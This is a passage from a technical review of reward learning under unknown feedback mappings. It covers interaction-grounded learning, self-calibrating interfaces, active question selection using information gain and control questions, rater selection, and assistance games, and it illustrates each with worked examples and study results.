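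Xie and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The learner saw a digit and guessed what it was. It then received an image of a handwritten 1 if it was right or a 0 if it was wrong, without being told what either image meant. From 60,000 random guesses it learned to name 82% of digits correctly. A learner that saw the reward for each guess reached 86%, and one that saw the correct label for every image reached 91%. Hiding the meaning of the feedback therefore reduced accuracy only slightly in this test, but the test was easy, and they acknowledge that a learner could have solved it by sorting the feedback images into two clusters.

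They also prove that clustering alone can fail. Suppose a correct guess produces an image of a 3, and a wrong guess produces any other digit with equal probability. Random guesses are right 10% of the time, so all ten digits appear equally often, just as they would if 7 were the sign of success. A method that uses only the feedback images must decode them the same way in both cases. E2G can tell the cases apart because it also uses which guesses came before which images. When 3 is the sign of success, some policy makes a 3 appear every time, but no policy makes a 7 appear every time.

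### Signals that also contain the action

The independence assumption often fails. If a screen shows a number and a brain scanner records the viewer's response, the recording will reflect both the number and whether the viewer thinks it is right. E2G can then fail badly. Suppose the commuter names the dish before humming or tapping. The learner can decode the word "soup" as success and serve soup every evening. This raises its apparent success rate from 25% to 100%, a gain of 75 points, compared with 26 points for the correct pair.

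Xie, Saran and colleagues allow the signal to depend on the action in any way, as long as the context affects it only through the reward. Their method, AI-IGL, handles one action at a time. Suppose the commuter, after soup, always hums on rainy evenings and always taps on dry ones. With the dish held fixed, the weather can affect the sound only by affecting whether soup was the right choice. The learner therefore looks for two rules, one that predicts from the weather whether soup was right and one that infers it from the sound. The rules should agree on the real evenings but not after the learner shuffles the sounds among the evenings.

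This shows that soup suits either the rainy evenings or the dry ones, but it doesn't show which. To find out, the learner has to know whether soup is right on more or less than half of all evenings. If it is less than half, and it rains on a quarter of evenings, soup must suit the rainy ones. The learner repeats this separately for each dish, so a hum could mean success after soup and failure after salad. To allow this flexibility, the designers need a rough idea of how often each action succeeds. AI-IGL's guarantee also assumes that the signal and the action together reveal the reward without error, which E2G does not require.

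In a large test on standard classification problems, the feedback consisted of the learner's own answer and a 0 or 1 for whether it was right. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Method | All 271 datasets | The 83 with at least 70,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Learner that knows the reward | 58% | 58% |
| AI-IGL | 36% | 50% |
| The 2021 method | 16% | 12% |
| Same answer every time | 25% | 23% |

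The 2021 method did worse than always giving the same answer. AI-IGL came close to the learner that knew the reward, but only on the large datasets. In a second test, a simulated person imagined a 7, 8 or 9, and the learner guessed the number from simulated brain scans. AI-IGL was right 89% of the time with the least noise and 64% with the most, while the 2021 method stayed at about 33%, the rate for random guessing.

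Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, keep the independence assumption but look for a decoder that comes as close as possible to satisfying it. They use *mutual information* $I$, which is zero when knowing one quantity says nothing about another. If $R_\psi$ is the decoded reward, they minimise

$$I(Y;X,A\mid R_\psi)-\lambda\,I(X,A;R_\psi).$$

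The first term penalises any link between the signal and the context or action that the decoded reward does not explain. The second, with weight $\lambda$, favours decoders whose rewards depend on what the learner did and when. A decoder and its opposite can score equally well, so the learner picks the one under which random actions succeed less than half the time.

On the handwritten digits, this method matched E2G when the feedback was clean (both about 82%) and beat it whenever some of the feedback images were misleading. With 10% of the images replaced, its average accuracy was between 65% and 74%, depending on what information the replacements carried about the context and the guess. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 10 to 16 points. The method therefore tolerates some violations of independence, but Hu and colleagues leave dropping the assumption to future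 work.

### Signals that differ from person to person

People may also use the same signal in opposite ways. Ana might hum when she likes her dinner and tap when she doesn't, while Ben does the reverse. In *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) let the signal depend on the context, which can include who the person is. They assume that the signal does not depend on the action once the context and reward are fixed.

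Their learner takes random actions and then trains a model to guess, from the context and the signal, which action it took. Let $f(x,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ succeeds in context $x$. The correct guess is

$$P(a\mid x,y)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{f(x,a)}{\sum_{a'}f(x,a')} & \text{if } y \text{ signals success,}\\[2ex]\dfrac{1-f(x,a)}{K-\sum_{a'}f(x,a')} & \text{if } y \text{ signals failure.}\end{cases}$$

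If only one of the four dinners suits Ben tonight, a tap shows exactly which dinner he had, while a hum leaves three equally likely possibilities. A signal that points strongly to one action therefore means success, and the learner can apply this test to each person separately. The test works only if success is rare in every context, not just on average, and at least one action succeeds often enough. If the success probabilities of the four dinners add up to 1, the best dinner must succeed more than a third of the time.

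In their version of the digit test, a correct guess produced an image of the next digit up and a wrong guess produced an image of the next digit down. An image of a 5 meant success if the original digit was a 4 and failure if it was a 6. The learner still named 90% of new digits correctly. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of this to replacing a sharp cut-off between success and failure with a gradual one, so that small errors in the model do not flip the decoded reward. Their theory supports this, but the evidence from this test is weak because the gradual version scored 90.3% and the sharp one 89.4%, over four runs that varied by about four points.

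They also trained a learner to choose among one good and four bad answers to a question, using only a simulated user's written reactions. It learned to pick the good answers. However, the learner was a pretrained language model that had presumably already read many thanks and complaints, so the result is weaker evidence about learning from unfamiliar signals.

*Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to tasks with several steps, such as most chatbot conversations, in which the reward comes at the end. The signal may now depend on the context and the final state, but not on the path to that state or on the last action. The learner first works out how to reach each final state, then tries random actions there and decodes the signals as before.

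In longer tasks, a conversation can reach a point where every reply is equally good or bad. The learner cannot infer the reward from the signals there, so the designers have to supply it, for example by assigning a value of 0 when a chatbot can only answer "I don't know". In a simulated three-step task, the signal had its normal meaning in 70% of episodes and the opposite meaning in the rest. The learner's average reward approached 0.7, close to the best possible 0.729. On two-turn conversations about booking restaurants and films, its average reward reached 0.95 out of 1.

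None of these methods lets the signal depend freely on both the context and the action. That would again allow the case of the commuter who only names the dish and the weather.

A learner that already understands the person's language has a better starting point. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) studies learning from feedback in words when the rewards are hidden, and shows that detailed comments can sometimes teach a learner exponentially faster than the rewards would. According to Zhang and colleagues (2026), guarantees of this kind rely on a dependable way to verify the signals.

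### Finding the task that makes the signals consistent

Another approach lists the things a person might want and checks which of them would make the person's signals consistent. *IFTT-PIN* (McConkey, Ayranci et al., 2024) describes a keypad that works this way. The screen shows the digits 0 to 9, some in yellow and the rest in grey, above nine blank buttons. The user privately decides which buttons mean "my digit is yellow" and which mean "my digit is grey", and the colours change after each press. The keypad rules out any digit that would require the same button to have meant both colours.

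Suppose the choice is down to four digits, and the user presses the same button three times.

| Digit | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yellow | Yellow | Grey | Ruled out in round 3 |
| 2 | Yellow | Grey | Yellow | Ruled out in round 2 |
| 3 | Grey | Grey | Grey | Consistent |
| 4 | Grey | Yellow | Yellow | Ruled out in round 2 |

The keypad has learned that the user's digit is 3 and that the button means grey, without being given either. *Interactive introduction to self-calibrating interfaces* (2022) extends the idea from buttons to points on a map, sketches and spoken words.

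In a study with 24 people, McConkey and colleagues compared this keypad with one whose buttons had fixed colours. With this keypad, people who watched recordings of someone entering a PIN were about 8.5 times slower to decode it, while entering a PIN was only about 1.4 times slower. But the keypad has no secret information, so a computer with the recording could make the same deductions as the keypad.

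Brain signals are too noisy for such a strict rule, so Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues used a statistical one in *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*. A simulated robot moves around a five-by-five grid, and the user wants it to reach one of the 25 squares. After each move, the robot receives a signal that means "correct" or "wrong", but it doesn't know which. For each possible goal, it labels every past signal with the meaning the signal would have if that goal were the true one. It then trains a classifier on all but one of the signals and checks whether the classifier predicts the label of the one left out. Labels based on the true goal should be easy to predict, because signals with the same meaning resemble each other. The robot settles on a goal when that goal's score is more than nine times the score of every other goal.

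They tested this with recordings from people who had watched a device move towards or away from a target. The usual method requires 30 to 40 minutes of collecting signals with known meanings before it can be used. In the simulations, the first goal the new method settled on was always the right one. Classifiers calibrated on 200 to 400 labelled signals, then left unchanged, found the right first goal only 23% to 76% of the time, depending on the quality of the signals and the length of the calibration. In one run, the new method identified the first goal after 85 steps and the second after only 49 more, because it could reuse the signals it had already decoded.

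The method could not identify a goal within 500 steps when the artificial signals were so noisy that even a classifier trained on the correct labels would be right less than 60% of the time. It also works only if the true goal is on its list of possible goals and the meaning of each signal stays the same. Grizou and colleagues note that a live user's brain signals may change as the robot makes mistakes, and recordings cannot capture this.

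### Tasks that mirror each other

After two rounds on the keypad, both 1 and 3 were still possible because they had been opposite colours each time. No number of presses could separate them until the keypad showed them in the same colour.

Grizou and colleagues describe the same problem for a robot in a T-shaped world, where the goal is at the left or right end of the bar. If the robot only moves left and right along the bar, every move that is correct for one goal is wrong for the other, so the signals can be read in two opposite ways. If it only moves up and down the trunk, it learns what the signals mean, because moving up is correct for both goals, but it learns nothing about which goal the user wants. It needs both kinds of move. On the grid, a robot that always headed for the most likely goal rarely made enough of both, while one that chose moves to reduce its uncertainty about the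 goal and the signals together found the goal fastest.

The method would fail without the trunk. If a robot could only move left or right in a plain corridor with a possible goal at each end, both goals would always be consistent with the signals. Grizou and colleagues leave the effect of such symmetries as an open question, but a simple remedy in this case is to let the robot also stand still in the middle of the corridor. Standing still there is wrong whichever end the user has in mind, so the user's response shows which signal means "wrong".

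## Choosing questions that reduce both uncertainties

Standing still in the corridor helps the robot only by revealing something about the feedback mapping. Most methods for choosing questions would never select this move, because they treat the mapping as known and score each question by how much its answer would reveal about the utility.

### Information gain when the mapping is known

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had a learner choose which pairs of trajectories to show people in a simulated driving task. The learner gives each candidate utility a weight and, after each answer, multiplies that weight by the probability of the answer under that utility. It chooses the pair that would remove the most total weight, or *volume*, before the weights are rescaled. This learner found the utility faster than one that did not choose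 its questions.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found that this rule gives the highest possible score to a useless question, one that compares two identical trajectories. Either answer has a probability of 50% under every utility, so every weight halves, and no two-option question can remove more than half of the volume. They explain that the rule works in practice because the search for the best question usually stops at a different one. It still tends to produce hard questions. To find out how fast a robot should reach for a plate, it might offer speeds of 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, which nobody can tell apart.

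They recommend *expected information gain* instead. If $u$ is the utility, $Q$ the question and $q$ the answer, the gain is

$$I(u;q\mid Q)=H(q\mid Q)-\mathbb{E}_u\big[H(q\mid u,Q)\big],$$

where $H$ is entropy in bits, which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is large when the learner cannot predict the answer. The second is large when the answer would be unpredictable even to someone who knew the utility, as it is when the options are nearly equal. The best questions are therefore hard for the learner to predict but easy for the person to answer. Two identical trajectories score 1 − 1 = 0.

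Suppose the commuter is equally likely to prefer salad or doughnuts and answers truthfully 90% of the time. Asking which they prefer has an expected gain of $1-0.47=0.53$ bits. If they say "salad", the expected gain from asking again is 0.21 bits, and after a second "salad" it falls to 0.03. Bıyık and colleagues also give each question a penalty and prove that the learner should stop when no question's expected gain exceeds its penalty. If the penalty is equivalent to 0.1 bits, the learner stops after two matching answers.

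*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared the two rules on simulated users and on real people, who each answered 15 questions chosen by each rule. Information gain led to faster learning and fewer wrong answers, especially among the early questions.

### When the mapping is unknown too

Suppose a principal is equally likely to prefer dinner $x$ or dinner $y$. They are also equally likely to be someone who answers truthfully 90% of the time or someone who answers falsely 90% of the time. (In the Boltzmann model, the second kind of person has a negative $\beta$.) If the learner asks which dinner they prefer, the answer is "$x$" with probability 1/2 whichever one they like, so it gives no information about their preference.

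The learner could also ask a *control question*, one whose true answer it already knows, such as whether the principal would rather have dinner or an empty plate. The learner can't learn anything about $x$ and $y$ from this answer alone either, but the two answers together are informative. The table shows the probability of each combination if the principal says "$x$" and then answers the control question correctly.

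| Principal | At the start | After "$x$" | After the control question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers $x$, answers truly | 25% | 45% | 81% |
| Prefers $y$, answers falsely | 25% | 45% | 9% |
| Prefers $x$, answers falsely | 25% | 5% | 1% |
| Prefers $y$, answers truly | 25% | 5% | 9% |

The learner is now 82% sure that the principal prefers $x$. The order of the questions makes no difference. If the control question comes first, a correct answer makes the learner 90% sure that the principal answers truly, so the next answer is reliable with probability $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$ and provides $1-0.68=0.32$ bits of information. A wrong answer to the control question is just as useful, because the learner can reverse the principal's next answer.

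A rule that looks one step ahead at the utility alone gives both questions a score of zero. With any cost for asking, it stops before it starts. The remedy is to score what an answer reveals about the utility and the mapping $m$ together:

$$I(u,m;q\mid Q)=H(q\mid Q)-\mathbb{E}_{u,m}\big[H(q\mid u,m,Q)\big].$$

Both questions now score 0.53 bits. After the principal says "$x$", asking about $x$ and $y$ again scores only 0.21 bits, while the control question still scores 0.53, so the learner asks each question once. Without the control question, it could ask about $x$ and $y$ forever and become certain that the principal either prefers $x$ and answers truthfully or prefers $y$ and answers falsely, but it would still give each possibility 50%.

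The example also shows the limits of a guarantee that Bıyık and colleagues prove for choosing questions one at a time. With about three times as many questions, this approach gathers at least 95% of the information that the best sequence would. The proof requires that questions never give more information together than the sum of what each gives separately. That holds if the answers are independent once the utility is known, but an unknown mapping affects every answer and so links them. In the example, two questions that separately give no information about the utility give 0.32 bits together. The guarantee still applies to information about the utility and mapping combined, but not to information about the utility alone.

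The joint score counts every fact about the mapping equally, so a learner could ask many questions to measure how often someone misreads a menu even after it knows enough to order for them. Looking two steps ahead and scoring only information about the utility avoids this and correctly values the pair of questions at 0.32 bits, but it takes far more computation, since 100 possible questions make 10,000 ordered pairs.

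### What a control question takes for granted

A control question works only if the designers are right about the answer. Suppose a commuter who always answers truthfully has had a late lunch and would rather have the empty plate. When they say so, the learner becomes 90% sure that they answer falsely. If they then say they prefer salad to a doughnut, the learner is 82% sure that they prefer the doughnut.

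More questions make this worse. If the commuter truthfully chooses the empty plate several more times, the learner becomes almost certain that they answer falsely, and each "salad" then strengthens its belief in doughnuts. The commuter's answers can't correct this error, because a truthful salad lover who wants an empty plate gives the same answers as a contrary doughnut lover who wants dinner. The known answer, that the commuter prefers dinner to an empty plate, is therefore a normative assumption, although often a very safe one.

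The principal must also answer the control question in the same way as the real one. Ghosal and colleagues relied on this too when they fit $\beta$ using calibration tasks, which are a series of control questions. They acknowledge that it may be hard to get people to adopt the reward they are given.

### Choosing whom to ask

When several raters share the same utility, the learner can choose which of them to ask. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, found that the most reliable rater is not always the most informative. The table compares two raters with known values of $\beta$ who choose between salad and a doughnut in two situations. In each situation, the learner considers two gaps in utility equally likely.

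| What the learner does not know | Gain from a rater with $\beta=1$ | Gain from a rater with $\beta=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Whether salad is better or worse by 1 | 0.16 bits | 0.94 bits |
| Whether salad is better by 1 or by 3 | 0.07 bits | 0.003 bits |

The reliable rater is the better one to ask which food is better. But they choose salad more than 99% of the time whether the utility gap is 1 or 3, so their answer gives almost no information about the gap's size. The less reliable rater's answer gives more, because they choose salad 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 95% if it is 3.

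Barnett and colleagues tested this with 21 simulated raters, whose reliability $\beta$ ranged from 0 to 4, and a learner that had to infer how much people cared about a restaurant's cleanliness, vegan options and spiciness. At each step, the learner asked the rater whose answer would most reduce its expected error. Over 100 questions, this worked better than always asking the most reliable rater, asking one at random or asking one with $\beta=1$. The learner mostly chose reliable raters at first, to find out which restaurants were better, and less reliable ones later, to find out how much better they were.

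This use of mistakes depends on knowing $\beta$. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, prove that comparisons determine each rater's $\beta$ only up to a common scale. If one rater chooses salad over a doughnut 88% of the time and another does so 73% of the time, the first rater's $\beta$ is twice the second's, but neither value can be calculated without knowing the difference in utility between the two foods. One pair of options with a known difference would fix the scale, so it could serve as another kind of control question.

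In a simulated test with two raters, whose $\beta$ values were 0.01 and 1, the estimates had a mean squared error of 0.061 after scaling the larger estimate to 1, or a typical error of about 0.25. This is accurate enough to tell the raters apart, but not to measure the noisier rater's $\beta$.

Freedman and colleagues also let the learner decide when to ask. At each step it can either act, which earns a reward that it doesn't see, or pay a rater to compare two items. It plans several steps ahead, so it can ask a question now to improve later decisions. In one of their examples, a system recommends AI conferences to a student and asks professors which kinds of paper are relevant. In one version, application papers are worth 8, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1, and the best choice is the conference with the most application papers. If application papers were worth only 6, another conference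 would be better even though the order of the three kinds would be the same, so the system needs to know more than the order.

They ran 20 such tasks 25 times each, with professors whose $\beta$ values were 0, 0.01 and 50. The planning learner earned more reward, and estimated relevance more accurately, than learners that gathered feedback for a fixed period and then stopped. Part of this advantage probably comes from the choice of professor, because the fixed learners could ask only the one with $\beta=0.01$, who picks the better of two papers just 52% of the time when their values differ by 7. A better comparison is with a planning learner that could choose when to ask but not whom, which usually failed to find the best conference.

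In a second example, the "raters" were three tests for COVID-19 in a simulated vaccine trial: a symptom survey costing \$1.20, an antigen test costing \$42 and a PCR test costing \$62. The planning learner found the best vaccine with few tests. A baseline that chose vaccines at random without testing anyone earned slightly more reward during the trial, but could not identify the best vaccine. Paying for information is worthwhile only if the planned objective includes enough later decisions that depend on that information.

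All of this assumes that raters differ in reliability but not in what they want. A learner that expects shared tastes may mistake a reliable rater with unusual tastes for an unreliable one and stop asking them questions. Freedman and colleagues warn that biased reliability estimates could exclude whole groups of people in this way.

### Choosing the form of the question

The learner can also choose what kind of feedback to request. The best choice depends on $\beta$, as the diner's orders showed, and also on how much effort the feedback takes and how likely the person is to give it. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) consider all three factors for a robot that is learning to avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. The robot can ask the person to approve actions, correct them, rank them or demonstrate safe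 ones, or it can follow the person's gaze.

The robot groups similar situations and asks more questions in the groups where earlier feedback contradicted its predictions. It then picks a form of feedback based on how informative that form has been, how much effort it requires from the person and how likely they are to respond. Forms it has seldom used get a bonus. In four simulated tasks, the side effects were as mild as or milder than those under the other methods.

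The robot sometimes took a longer route as a result. In the vase task, its average cost of reaching the goal was 63, compared with 36 for a robot that ignored side effects and 54 for one that knew the true penalties, so it seems to have avoided some things unnecessarily. In a city-navigation task, the figures were 49, 36 and 51, respectively.

Anand and Saisubramanian assume that feedback is accurate, so the only uncertainty about the person is whether they will respond. But each form of feedback has a built-in mapping, and some of these mappings are doubtful. After a correction, the robot treats every action except the corrected one as unacceptable in that situation. When the person ranks two safe actions, the robot marks the lower-ranked one as unacceptable. A person could therefore answer honestly every time and still teach the robot to avoid harmless actions. Anand and Saisubramanian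 leave tests with real users to future work.

### Asking about what a person overlooked

Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee might keep the cup upright but pass a laptop at varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on the cup. *Robots That Know What to Ask*, published in May 2026, models a demonstration $\tau$ as having probability

$$P(\tau)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\sum_i\beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big),$$

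where $\phi_i$ measures a feature such as distance to the laptop, $\theta_i$ is how much the person values it and $\beta_i$ is how carefully they attend to it. Only the product $\beta_i\theta_i$ affects behaviour. If it is near zero, the demonstrations can't show which factor is responsible.

The robot solves this by asking a question that changes one of the factors. It first looks for features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if the person were attending to them, and uses a language model to discard those that are irrelevant to the task. It then names a feature it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations. If the request works, the request raises $\beta_i$ without changing $\theta_i$, so if the person's demonstrations still pass the laptop at varying distances, the person probably doesn't care about that distance.

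In a study with a real robot arm, 12 people gave three extra demonstrations for each task. When the robot named the neglected feature, the quality of the learned reward rose by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned. The small gain comes partly from giving the new demonstrations more weight as evidence about the named feature, which is reasonable only if people attended to that feature. The participants knew all four goals of the task in advance, and the robot always named the right feature, so the study did not test how well the robot identifies which features real people neglect.

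Asking for more demonstrations makes a person repeat a task they have already struggled with. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026) uses comparisons instead. The robot keeps what it learned about the features the person taught well, assumes that irrelevant features have a weight near zero, and discards its estimates for the neglected ones. Choosing pairs of trajectories by information gain then favours those that differ in the neglected features, because most of the uncertainty is about those features. The robot can also tell the person which features to focus on.

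Across 20 simulated settings, discarding the misleading estimates improved the results by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with ordinary information gain. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions in one setting. In a study with 12 people, both the corrected estimates and the explanations improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each), and they helped more together than separately. Again, the robot was given the correct list of neglected features.

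The simulations show that, without that list, the robot can wrongly decide that the person neglected a feature. It then throws away good evidence and needs extra questions to recover it. With narrow explanations, when only one feature had been neglected, the results improved at first and then got worse as the robot kept directing attention to that feature. The robot can't learn how much spilled coffee a person would accept to keep it away from the laptop if it only gets answers about the laptop. One participant in the study was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but have not tested this.

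### Learning how a person's body responds

Sometimes the learner can't offer the options it wants to ask about. A powered leg brace can change its settings, but the wearer cares about outcomes, such as how tiring it is to walk, and the same settings affect different bodies differently. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) has the learner estimate, at the same time, how settings affect the person's body, how much the person values each outcome, and the $\beta$ with which they choose.

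At each step, the person tries a new setting and says whether they prefer its result to the previous one. Park and Collins score each possible trial by how much it would reduce the remaining uncertainty about many other settings, especially those close to the boundary between better and worse than the current one. A trial can score well because it reveals what the person likes, how their body responds, or both. A standard information-gain rule would instead pick the setting whose *predicted* outcome makes the most informative comparison, but an uncertain prediction may be wrong.

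The experiment used 30 simulated users with eight outcomes each. To predict preferences with a 10% error rate, the learner needed 958 questions when it chose settings at random, 563 with the standard rule and 413 with the new one. At two minutes per question, the new rule saves 18 hours compared with random choice but still takes almost 14 hours. When the options differed at least moderately in value, about 50 questions were enough.

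The standard rule did worse than random choice in the tests with the most outcomes. Park and Collins think it chose questions on which poorly supported guesses about unfamiliar outcomes differed. Leaving out an outcome that people cared about did much more harm than including one they did not care about, because no choice of questions can identify the value of an omitted outcome. Adding $\beta$ to the unknowns does not fix its scale, so the learner's prior has to do that. Park and Collins have not yet tested the method with real people, whose answers may not follow the assumed choice model.

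### When a wrong mapping picks the questions

A learner uses its behavioural model both to choose questions and to interpret the answers. Ghosal and colleagues separated the effects of these two uses in a simulation where $\beta$ was 10 for comparisons, 1 for stop commands and 0.1 for demonstrations, while the default learner assumed 1 for all three. Using the right $\beta$ to choose questions mattered a great deal, because the default learner underrated comparisons. When they made every kind of feedback less reliable than the default learner assumed, with demonstrations the most reliable, using the right $\beta$ to interpret the answers had a significant effect.

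A wrong model can also lead the learner to avoid the evidence that would correct it. Suppose the learner can find out what the tempted commuter prefers either by offering them both foods outside the doughnut shop or by asking in the morning what they would like that evening. The learner assumes that people choose the food they prefer 95% of the time when both are in front of them, but name it correctly only 70% of the time when asked in advance. In fact, someone who prefers salad takes the doughnut 80% of the time at the shop, and morning answers are correct 90% of the time.

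| Question | Gain the learner expects | Gain under the true mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Offer both foods at the shop | 0.71 bits | 0.04 bits |
| Ask in the morning | 0.12 bits | 0.53 bits |

The learner makes the offer at the shop. If the commuter takes the doughnut on four evenings out of five, the learner becomes 99.99% sure that they prefer doughnuts. If it had asked in the morning and heard "salad" four times out of five, it would have been 93% sure of salad, even with its mistaken view of those answers' reliability. Overestimating reliability therefore makes the learner both choose the misleading question and trust the answer too much.

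Comparing the answers with the model's predictions can expose some of these errors. Merker and colleagues cite earlier work in which a robot similarly flags behaviour that none of its hypotheses explains. After 50 offers at the shop, the commuter has taken about 40 doughnuts and 10 salads. If people chose their favourite 95% of the time, only about one in 6,000 series of 50 choices would contain ten or more exceptions. But this check shows only that 95% is too high. Lowering it to 80% makes the model fit perfectly, and the learner still concludes that the commuter prefers doughnuts.

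Repeating the offer has the same limitation, because the temptation recurs and the answers stay consistent. The learner needs to ask in other ways, including some that its model rates as uninformative. One safeguard is to choose some questions at random, so that the assumed mapping does not determine every question. If the learner asks on ten mornings and hears "salad" nine times, it has strong reason to doubt its model, because a doughnut lover with 70% reliability would say "salad" that often in only about one of 7,000 sets of ten answers.

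The disagreement does not show which answers to believe. The commuter may be tempted at the shop, or may say "salad" in the morning because it sounds more respectable. Control questions would help only if they provoked the same temptation or embarrassment and the designers already knew the answers. Otherwise, the designers have to decide which answer is closer to what the commuter values.

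## When the learner's behaviour changes the feedback

People may answer differently when they know that an assistant will act on their answers. The commuter who says "salad" in the morning may be reporting what they want or trying to teach the assistant to ignore the evening's doughnuts. The assistant can also affect the answers by choosing when to ask and what to offer. In both cases the feedback mapping depends partly on the learner, so a model of the commuter built before the assistant arrived may no longer be accurate.

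### A game in which the person can teach

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models reward learning as a game between a person and a robot, later often called an *assistance game*. Each player sees the other's actions, and both receive the same reward, $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$, where $a^H$ is the person's action and $a^R$ is the robot's. Only the person knows $\theta$, which determines what they value. The rules don't require the person to teach or the robot to learn, but teaching and learning can both increase the shared reward, because a better-informed robot can choose actions that the person values more.

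In their example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta=0.49$. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that assumes the person is working alone would conclude from two staples that staples are clearly better and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 0.446 and 0.554.

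Standard inverse reinforcement learning therefore gives people a reason to violate its assumption that they simply pursue their reward. There is some evidence that people do this. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people changed their judgements when they believed their answers would shape a learning system.

The best joint strategy assumes that the person and the robot have coordinated perfectly beforehand, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program people to follow such a plan. Later work made larger games solvable. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the person is rational. *AssistanceZero* (2025) went from games with about ten possible goals to one with about $10^{400}$.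 The robot still needs to know whether a particular person is teaching.

### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) consider a robot that is learning from a person's behaviour whether it may walk on the grass. Suppose the robot starts out 50% sure that the grass is forbidden. If the grass is allowed, a *literal* person, who is not teaching, uses grass and pavement equally often, while a *teaching* person walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. When the robot sees someone take the pavement, it becomes 67% sure that the grass is forbidden if it assumes the person is literal, and certain if it assumes they are teaching. The robot therefore learns too little if it mistakes a teaching person for a literal one, and it can become certain of something false if it makes the opposite mistake.

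They prove that the second mistake is never the less costly of the two. Let $U(H,R)$ be the shared payoff, with subscripts for a literal or teaching person $H$ and for a robot $R$ that expects one or the other:

$$U(H_{\text{teach}},R_{\text{teach}})\ge U(H_{\text{teach}},R_{\text{lit}})\ge U(H_{\text{lit}},R_{\text{lit}})\ge U(H_{\text{lit}},R_{\text{teach}}).$$

The outer inequalities hold because each robot responds as well as possible to the person it expects. The middle one holds because a teaching person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. The literal robot therefore has the better worst case, but the ranking does not show which robot does better on average.

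In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) argue that a robot should expect the person to teach it through their actions. In their example, a person and a robot each add one block to a half-built structure. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot starts 20% sure of A, and the person, who wants A, puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted B would be equally likely to start at the side or on top, so a literal robot, which doesn't expect teaching, becomes only 33% sure of A. It puts its block on top and builds B. Starting on top would have been evidence for B, so the person has no way to get A. This happens whenever the robot's initial belief in A is below a third, however rational it assumes the person to be.

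A robot that expects the person to be teaching it reasons that someone who wanted B would have started on top to remove any doubt, so it infers A from the side block. The table shows how often each robot builds the right shape if 20% of people want A and nobody makes random errors.

| Robot | People who teach | People who do not |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 80% | 80% |
| Expects teaching | 100% | 60% |

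With these numbers, a learner that expects teaching does better on average if more than half of people teach. It also lets everyone who wants A get it, whether or not they mean to teach. It does worse for people who want B and happen to start at the side. Lazarski and Fisac argue that responding to the person in this way is valuable even when the learner's model of them is inaccurate.

Their guarantee covers only tasks in which every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. It also assumes perfectly rational people. The only reason for someone who wants B to start on top is the small chance that a literal robot would misread a side block, and real people may not notice it. Lazarski and Fisac tested the method only in simulation.

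The available human data favour the literal robot. Milli and Dragan used the routes 60 people took across a grid where each of three tile colours was either safe or lost them points. Some people earned only their own points, while others also earned the points of a learner who would see their route. Even with people who were trying to teach, the robot that expected teaching was less accurate than the literal robot at inferring which colours were safe, although that difference was not significant. The teaching model described only 70% of those people better than the literal model did. In simulations, a similar mixture of teaching and literal behaviour lowered the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching to 90%, which explains only part of its poor performance on the human data.

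A model that predicted people's routes better did not help that robot. Milli and Dragan prove that better prediction can even make inference worse. In their example, the learner gives two rewards equal prior probability, but one is twice as common in the data. The learner assigns the true rewards a combined probability of 12.5% with the model that predicts behaviour better and 14.8% with the worse one, because the worse model's error happens to offset the wrong prior.

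### Learning each other's habits

A person and an assistant could also adapt to each other over many rounds. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives both players learning algorithms that don't require them to agree on a code for communicating. Over time, the pair's average reward approaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would earn. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is wrong.

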